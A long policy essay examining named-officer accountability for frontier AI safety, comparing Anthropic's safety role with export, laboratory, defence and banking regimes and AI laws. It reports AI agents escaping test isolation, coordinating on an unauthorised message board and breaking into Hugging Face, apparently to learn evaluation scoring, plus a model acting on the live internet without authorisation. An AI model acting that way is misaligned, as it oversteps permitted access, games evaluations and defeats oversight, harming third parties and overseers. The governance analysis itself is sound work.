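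Most companies don't manage an exchange this good. Calvin asked hard questions, and Amodei answered them at length and admitted some mistakes. However, Amodei could have ignored the questions, and Calvin had no way to act on a bad answer. The exchange also took place six months after Anthropic had chosen its partners.

The choice affected governments as well as firms. A government left off the list would want to know whether Anthropic had considered its agencies or suppliers for access and, if so, who turned them down and why. Amodei said that the delay was expensive, but that does not answer those questions. An RSO could record each refusal and the reason for it, and the company could show the relevant part of the record to a government that asked. That would be a modest improvement, because the government would get an explanation but would still have no say in the decision.

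Anthropic may reasonably reply that someone had to choose quickly, and that publishing the selection process might have helped attackers work out who was unprotected. I would accept that argument for the first few weeks, but it gets weaker as the months pass.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

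Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so the useful questions for an inquiry are about earlier, more routine decisions: who judged the agents' isolation good enough, who was responsible for watching their traffic, and who could have stopped the evaluation when the first odd traffic appeared in May. METR's findings about the agents do not establish who these people were, or what the head of preparedness and the Safety and Security Committee knew before the audit in July.

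The named roles were also badly placed to prevent the break-in. Companies have mostly defined their officers' and committees' powers in terms of releases, but these agents were taking part in an internal test. A committee that can halt a release may have no reason to review an evaluation until something goes wrong. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

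OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal that it had temporarily paused some training because of such incidents, and Anthropic was the second. In one of Anthropic's cases, an outside company had set up a test environment wrongly, which gave the model internet access. According to Axios, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

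Anthropic's letter to Congress shows how much a forum depends on the company it is questioning. By Calvin's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the misconfigured test explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Congress can call witnesses and pass laws, which makes it a far stronger forum than Calvin was on X, but for a time it had an explanation that Anthropic no longer fully supported. A named officer who had signed the letter would at least have had a personal reason to check it first.

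### The November pause

Amodei's essay of 30 November described three steps, which some of the coverage confused. Anthropic paused general releases, and meant the pause to last until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports both of these steps but applies the six weeks to the release. In the essay, the six weeks refer to the third step, a delay in pretraining the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says Anthropic put off this first and largest stage of training from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve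 its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. An RSO could hardly have ordered those transfers. Slowing a company down properly requires control of its staff and budget, which is an argument for making the chief executive, as well as the RSO, accountable for a slowdown.

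It is unclear what part Kaplan, the RSO, played in the decision to pause. Amodei wrote that "we" decided, and neither CyberScoop nor Nolan mentioned the RSO. Kaplan may have pushed for the pause or only agreed to it, and only the first would be evidence that the role works.

Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic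 is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. This step got less attention, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a delay can set a company back substantially and still give the public little extra time.

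The delay may not even have been expensive. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but they may also have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown.

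Outsiders also have trouble checking that a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. The chance of exposure offers some protection, but a government should not rely on it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that companies would need to be able to verify one another's pauses, reasoning that also applies to Anthropic's own pause.

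### A private and a public calculation

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen even when the officer is honest and everyone agrees about the danger.

Suppose a company could remove a 0.2% chance of a $300 billion loss by delaying a release for 30 days. The company would bear 5% of that loss, through damages, lost customers and so on. Each day of delay would cost it $5 million.

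- The expected loss to everyone is 0.002 × $300 billion = $600 million.
- The company's share is 0.05 × $600 million = $30 million.
- The delay costs the company 30 × $5 million = $150 million.

Delaying the release would cost the company $150 million and avoid an expected loss to it of $30 million, so the company does better by releasing the model now. For everyone together, the delay avoids an expected loss of $600 million, so it is well worth the $150 million. An officer who insists on the delay is right to do so, but costs the company $120 million on average.

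That verdict can change if the delay also hurts other people. Users might go without a useful tool, and defenders might have to wait for a model that would have found flaws in their systems. The public gain from delaying is $600 million minus $150 million, or $450 million, so the release should go ahead if these other losses exceed that.

| Whose costs count | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Better choice |
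|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $30 million | $150 million | Release now |
| Everyone's, if delay costs only the company | $600 million | $150 million | Delay |
| Everyone's, if delay also costs others $450 million | $600 million | $600 million | Equally good |
| Everyone's, if delay also costs others $600 million | $600 million | $750 million | Release now |

Over 30 days, $450 million is $15 million a day. That is not absurd for a model like Mythos, which can help defenders worldwide at once. It also explains the appeal of what Anthropic did in April. Giving defenders early access cuts the cost of waiting, and keeping the model from the public preserves much of the benefit of waiting, as long as no partner leaks the model.

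If the other figures stay the same and a delay costs outsiders nothing, the company would delay only if that removed at least a 1% chance of the disaster. The public would want a delay for anything above 0.05%. Between those two numbers, the public would want the delay and the officer's employer would not. Nobody can currently measure such a risk well enough to be sure whether a model is above or below either number, so an officer under pressure can sincerely settle on a low estimate.

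Making the company pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap. In this example, the company would break even if it bore 25% of the loss instead of 5%. But 25% of $300 billion is $75 billion, nearly as much as the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in the largest initial share offering on record. Many companies could not pay that much, and the threat of losing money it does not have will not change a company's behaviour. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough, since "the incentives do not line up".

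The calculation is crude. Some of the company's $150 million would go to rivals that serve customers just as well, so the cost to society is probably lower than the figure in the table. The $300 billion may also include deaths, which many people would refuse to accept for any amount of revenue.

### Rivals, secrets and the missing mandate

Rivals could also undo the benefit of a delay. If another company released a similar model a few days later, the 30-day delay might remove only a 0.04% chance of the loss. That reduction is worth $120 million, less than the delay's $150 million cost, so even a perfectly public-spirited officer would have to allow the release. Anthropic made essentially the same argument in June for not pausing alone. It said that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed.

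Anthropic's main answer is what Amodei calls the race to the top, in which a company that behaves well at the frontier can push others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. There is some evidence for the wider claim, since GovAI counted 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. But a company can also lead others to lower their standards, and GovAI worried that rivals would use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz adds that staying at the frontier for the sake of influence makes everyone else race harder.

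A company officer also decides without most of what intelligence agencies know. An agency may have learned that a foreign intelligence service already knows about a software flaw, or that spies have infiltrated a firm on an access list, and may not be allowed to tell the company. Even the threshold of cyber capability that brings a model under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so an officer without clearance could approve a release without knowing how close the model is to that threshold.

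Every frontier developer should probably hire people with security clearances. A cleared officer could account more fully to the government, but might stop a release for reasons they cannot explain to their own board. Directors would then have to take the decision on faith.

Even if the officer is protected from dismissal, the company still controls the job. As the February rewrite shows, a company can change the rules the officer applies without overruling the officer. Even if it does so for good reasons, after a proper vote, and with the officer's full agreement, a government that relied on the old promise will have lost it.

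The companies have largely conceded that they lack a public mandate. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects contested judgement calls and many problems, but still prefers government oversight to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei deserves credit for asking for limits on the company he runs, but companies also help write those limits. Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better too.

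Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are too great to give up. Both arguments are serious, but they concern foreign policy and how much danger a population should accept, and voters normally expect some say in those decisions.

### What the role can and cannot pass

A company role can pass the test of authority to stop, at least for the company's own models, if its veto also covers internal use and large tests. However, none of the four episodes shows an RSO stopping something the chief executive wanted to do. The officer also has no authority outside the company, and so cannot stop a rival's model or recall stolen weights.

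The officer knows more than anyone outside the company about its tests, incidents and plans. Governments can use this knowledge if the officer has to share it with them. However, the officer cannot supply what only intelligence agencies know, and nobody outside can be confident that the officer's account is complete while the company controls all the evidence.

Independence from pressure is a harder test to pass. Protecting the officer's job and budget would greatly reduce pressure from the chief executive, but the company would still employ the officer, and in cases like the one above the right decision would still lose the company money. I think a well-designed role can partly pass this test, while a co-founder with a second executive job and a large shareholding mostly fails it.

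The company can dismiss a safety officer who fails or withhold their bonus. It can also choose not to, and it has good reason to avoid announcing the failure. A government needs consequences that do not depend on the company's willingness to accept embarrassment, and a company role cannot provide them.

A company role also cannot pass the test of standing to decide for those affected, even with a better officer or a more independent board. A company can consult the public and publish its reasons, but only a law can let the public make decisions that the company must obey.

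## Putting named responsibility into law

Legislatures have often made a private employee answer to the state. The law requires the company to appoint someone, defines the job, and lets the government act against the person or the company if the job isn't done. Arms exporters, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, defence contractors and British banks work under such rules, but the main laws on frontier AI don't go as far.

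### The export official who can refuse to sign

A US company needs State Department approval to export weapons or military technology, and it must choose one of its own employees, called an empowered official, to sign the application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.25 Empowered Official* (2021), since renumbered, requires the official to be a US person whom the company employs directly, to have written authority to sign for it, and to understand the penalties for breaking the export laws.

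The current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations gives the empowered official independent authority to investigate any part of a proposed export, check that it is legal, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". A company that demotes an official for refusing no longer meets a federal rule, whereas Anthropic could sideline its RSO and break, at most, its own policy. The protection is limited, however, because a company can appoint several empowered officials, and a manager refused by one can ask another.

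Anyone who wilfully breaks the Arms Export Control Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. Both the official who signs and anyone who bypasses the official carry that risk. In 2009 a court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for sharing controlled drone research with foreign students and taking some of it to China. The university's export control officer had told Roth beforehand that the controls applied, and prosecutors used the warning to show that he acted knowingly. An officer's objection can therefore be useful even when it is ignored, because the person who ignored it can no longer claim ignorance.

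Cases against individuals are unusual. The State Department mostly settles with companies, as in August 2024, when the aerospace company RTX agreed to pay $200 million. Nobody seems to have measured how often empowered officials refuse to sign, or how many illegal exports they prevent.

### The laboratory official whom the government approves

American laboratories that hold agents such as anthrax or the Ebola virus must register with the government and designate a Responsible Official. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* lets the laboratory pick the candidate, but a federal department must approve the choice after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Private owners and managers who control the laboratory go through the same vetting.

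The official must have authority to act for the laboratory and must be physically present there, not just available by phone. Every storage and work space needs an inspection each year, with a record of any faults and how the laboratory corrected them. The official must also give staff contact details for government hotlines where they can anonymously report problems, including problems with the official.

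Legislators writing AI laws should probably copy the rule on vacancies first. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately, and it may keep or use its pathogens only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. Anthropic, by contrast, could leave the RSO's post empty for months without having to tell anyone outside the company.

Federal law allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual who breaks these rules and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Suspension or revocation of the laboratory's registration is a greater threat. The laboratory must then stop all use of the agents at once, and it cannot restart while it appeals a revocation. According to the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspension covers the whole organisation, and outside agencies then investigate.

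The government rarely goes that far. For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 196 inspections in a system of 230 registered organisations. It denied access to 18 individuals and referred one organisation for enforcement, but suspended or revoked no registrations. Laboratories sent in 273 reports of possible releases, none of which had caused illness. The government therefore hears regularly about small failures at laboratories, while no government hears regularly about those at AI developers. The figures can't show whether the laboratories are very careful or the inspectors are lenient.

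Incidents can still go unreported under this system. In 2006 Texas A&M University failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis in one of its laboratories, even though it had a Responsible Official at the time. A small watchdog group found out the next year through public records requests. The government then suspended the university's work on these agents, and the university paid $1 million.

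### The security chiefs at defence contractors

A contractor that handles classified information must have a senior management official, usually the person who runs the site, and a facility security officer. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the senior official to appoint the security officer, who directs the daily work of protecting classified information. Both need a government clearance and must normally be US citizens.

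The senior official cannot delegate accountability for the site and must certify in writing each year that the contractor has inspected itself, briefed its other key managers and corrected any problems it found. Government reviewers visit regularly, sometimes unannounced. If an AI company worked this way, its chief executive could appoint an RSO but would remain accountable for safety.

The senior official must also use classified threat reports to make decisions. Company officers at AI developers mostly lack this information, and the arrangement shows that someone can receive it while remaining a private manager.

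The same section of the rules sets no personal penalty, though a manager who knowingly certifies something false commits a federal crime under the general law on false statements. A contractor that refuses a review can lose its eligibility for classified work. In *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, the law firm Blank Rome noted signs that the Pentagon's security agency meant to hold senior officials accountable. Evidence of the rules' effect is harder to find.

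### Senior managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could say they had not known what their subordinates were doing. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016.

The bank chooses its senior managers, but the regulators must approve them before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who runs what, so that no area is left without a responsible manager. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators must prove the failure, because in 2016 Parliament dropped a plan to make managers prove that they had acted properly. The regime gives managers no new powers, such as a right of veto.

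Parliament also made it a crime for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. The offence carries up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

The regulators have fined few individuals. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

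The Abarca case resembles what might happen at an AI company, because it involved a technical executive, a deadline, and a contractor who said everything was fine. The regulators identified something Abarca should have done and had not, without claiming that he caused the whole failure. This is the narrower responsibility that Thompson recommends.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because regulated firms were answering their regulator, and it doesn't show whether fewer banks got into trouble. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden, partly by reducing the number of posts that need approval in advance. It also wanted to shorten the legal deadline for approvals from three months to two. Even two months would be a long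 time for a frontier developer to wait for a safety officer, so an AI version of the regime would need approved deputies, as pathogen laboratories can have.

### What the AI laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement that the company was complying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and in 2025 signed a narrower law, SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened that law too, causing it to lose safety and liability provisions.

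California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought much closer to California's law, takes effect a year later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

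In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | None; the framework must describe internal governance | None whom the state can penalise | Members of management hold defined responsibilities for risk |
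| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection of its own; general state labour law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
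| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

All three sets of penalties apply only to the company. If a developer breaks SB 53, the state can't fine the executive who decided to break it, and the same is true under the RAISE Act and the EU rules.

The EU Code comes closest to creating an accountable role. Its commitment on allocating responsibility separates four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how well the company manages it, and checking the whole process through something like internal audit. The executive who does the monitoring must not also run activities that produce the risk, such as research. This rules out a chief science officer, although Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer post to one. But the company can appoint the executive without a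 public authority's approval, and the executive has no legal protection if they refuse something.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises harder to drop. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. A court could check what OpenAI had promised and whether the documents existed, without deciding whether the models were dangerous. However, a developer can reduce this legal exposure by promising less, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

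### Incidents and the people who report them

SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the act involve catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in losses. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

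The EU Code is better on this point because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and gives signatories five days to report them. Most countries have nothing comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Governments also hear about problems from employees. SB 53 protects an employee who warns of a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law, which is useful because the field has so few laws. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices that agents are reaching the open internet might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*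 (Winshell, 2025) traced this limit to late amendments.

"Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal. Employees who see something dangerous but lawful are left out, and in July that group could have included much of OpenAI's staff. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for the staff it covers and to update their directors on it every quarter, so the quarterly updates that Anthropic's Board receives are now partly required by law.

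### What the largest fine would cost

By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. SB 53's maximum fine looks small beside that:

- A year has 525,600 minutes, so $100 billion a year is about $190,000 a minute.
- $1 million divided by $190,000 a minute is a little over five minutes.

A company with half that revenue, or $50 billion a year, would earn enough to cover the fine in about ten and a half minutes. It would take about half an hour to cover New York's higher maximum of $3 million. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

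The comparison with the cost of delay is worse. In the earlier example with invented figures, each day of delay cost the company $5 million, so skipping a required week-long test would save $35 million. The company could pay the maximum fine for one violation and still be $34 million better off, even if the state were certain to catch it.

This somewhat overstates the case. One decision can involve several violations, and SB 53 leaves unclear whether a report published 30 days late counts as one violation or 30. A company found to have broken a safety law could also lose customers, and the finding could help people who sue it later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state. How the state counts violations could be one of those choices.

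### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI. The lawsuit is the best test so far of whether a developer can be held responsible after a failure has caused harm.

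Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs over several weeks that they had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

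The investigation has already made public OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Legal powers probably helped to obtain that number, but they have produced little else. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. A group of 15 states has separately demanded more openness from the company, as the Pennsylvania attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

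The defendants are two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. Bonta named no officer. In June, by contrast, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That suit is about ChatGPT's alleged harm to consumers, including children. Naming Altman makes the case more personal, but a chief executive is also the easiest person for an outsider to name without knowing who decided what.

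California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total could be large, depending on how the court counts violations. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, largely because the courts counted each misleading communication separately. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money, since a judge could set conditions for how the company isolates and monitors its tests.

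Even a complete victory would have limits. The suit came four months after the attack, and a trial could take years, during which OpenAI will train several more generations of models. Bonta answers to California's voters, which gives the case more legitimacy than anything a company officer could offer, but he cannot represent everyone affected. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign governments' health databases, and those governments have no part in the case. The claim about misleading assurances may also lead companies to publish fewer of them. The nuisance claim would not have this effect, because it depends on the danger to the public, regardless of what the company promised.

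### Whether one person should be liable

A suit against a company does little to change its managers' incentives. Personal liability could change them even when the company would gain from a release. An executive who might lose their career over a skipped test will ask whether someone ran it. They will also be able to give colleagues an understandable reason for refusing a release.

The penalty has to suit the person, because a $1 million fine would frighten most employees but hardly trouble a co-founder whose shares are worth billions. A ban from senior posts at frontier developers would worry both, and British regulators can already impose a similar ban on bankers. If a law does use fines, it should stop the company from paying them for the officer.

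People often object that the law would produce scapegoats, and some cases support this objection. Abarca paid a fine over TSB's failed migration, but the chief executive at the time did not. At Uber, the security chief Joe Sullivan hid a 2016 data breach by paying the hackers and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022, but prosecutors never charged the former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Sullivan was not blameless, since his crime was concealing the breach. Still, blame seems to fall easily on executives just below the chief executive, and an RSO would hold a position at that level.

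The defence contractors' rule partly deals with this by keeping accountability with the person in charge. An AI law could go further and make whoever takes the decision liable for it. If a chief executive overrules the officer, the chief executive should sign for the release and answer for it.

Liability also produces paperwork, some of it useful. A signed record of who approved a release, and on what evidence, makes the problem of many hands much easier to solve. But liability could also stop people from writing down their doubts. Anthropic's internal critics, for example, may write much less about a draft risk report if a prosecutor could later quote them against the colleague who approved it. A law should therefore treat a recorded objection that received a serious reply as evidence that the officer took reasonable steps.

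Good candidates may also refuse the job. British banks have filled their senior posts, but far fewer people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and those people can easily find work without the risk of a ban. A rule that stops the most dangerous work while the post is empty would give the company a strong reason to make the job attractive. The rule would not create more qualified people, so a government might have to start with the few largest developers.

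An officer who is liable for harm but never for delay will tend to refuse to release a model, even when defenders need it. This is another reason for the law to punish neglected duties rather than bad outcomes. The offences could be signing a false statement, approving a release without a required test, failing to report an incident, and ignoring a clear warning.

Even these narrower offences need proof. To show that an officer signed a false statement about a model's tests, a prosecutor would need to know what the tests found. Subpoena powers may not be enough to find out, since California already has them and, by Bonta's account, still can't get a full list of OpenAI's incidents.

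## Checking the company's account through outside examiners

A subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the company's lawyers decide how to answer it. An outside examiner can see the evidence earlier, sometimes before the company has decided what to do.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows what an outside examiner can add. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told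 readers more.

The public wording was not false. But one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the RSO and chief executive, who approve the report, would have to act if the company crossed it, so people in their position will tend to describe a figure of 1.97 as less than two.

### Four kinds of check

"Independent review" can mean at least four different things:

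- *Review of a written risk report.* The examiner reads the company's argument, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the conclusion follows. This catches bad reasoning, but the company chose what to argue about.
- *Audit of procedures.* The examiner checks whether the tests took place on time and the right people signed. A company can pass with tests that measure nothing useful.
- *Testing of the model.* The examiner runs its own tests and need not trust the company's. It learns little about how the company uses the model internally.
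- *Continuous presence.* The examiner works inside the company for months and can watch training, incidents and arguments as they happen. This is the most informative check, and the one in which an examiner most easily becomes a colleague.

METR has done the first of these several times. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's evidence included a survey on use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

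Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is in the business of evaluating models and wants the access it argues for, but it is right about the timing, since the agents broke in during an internal test.

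### The review rules in Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are both met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge the overall risk from it.

The research threshold is high. It is met only if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or break into every major operating system, would not trigger a compulsory review for that reason.

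In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Under the policy, though, only Anthropic's own conclusion counts. In July the company also clarified that it has not crossed the threshold if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress is no faster. There are decent reasons for that reading, but the company that would face the review also defines when it applies.

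Anthropic's management has less control over the second condition. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, regardless of the model's capabilities. If the trustees use that power, it matters more than the compulsory trigger.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it must consult the Board and get the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, someone will have to decide whether owning an index fund counts as a financial interest. Anthropic also says that reviewers should not be teams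 whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. This rule is sensible, but a small evaluator that studies only frontier models may struggle to meet it.

A reviewer receives the report within a week after the Board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report, so the review can influence only later decisions. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the Board and the trust consider a report.

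Thirty days may also be too short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the mid-July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was part of a larger investigation, which probably explains some of the delay, but a warning about July is much less useful in November.

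Anthropic can black out parts of the public version to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy, or to meet legal obligations. It may withhold material from the reviewer only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. The reviewer must keep the redacted material confidential but can say whether the redactions seem justified and whether they affect any disagreement. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, so it is possible that no single outsider will read the whole report.

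### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training.

The consulting firm Accenture became the first evaluator on 18 September, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic added a team from METR on 15 October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

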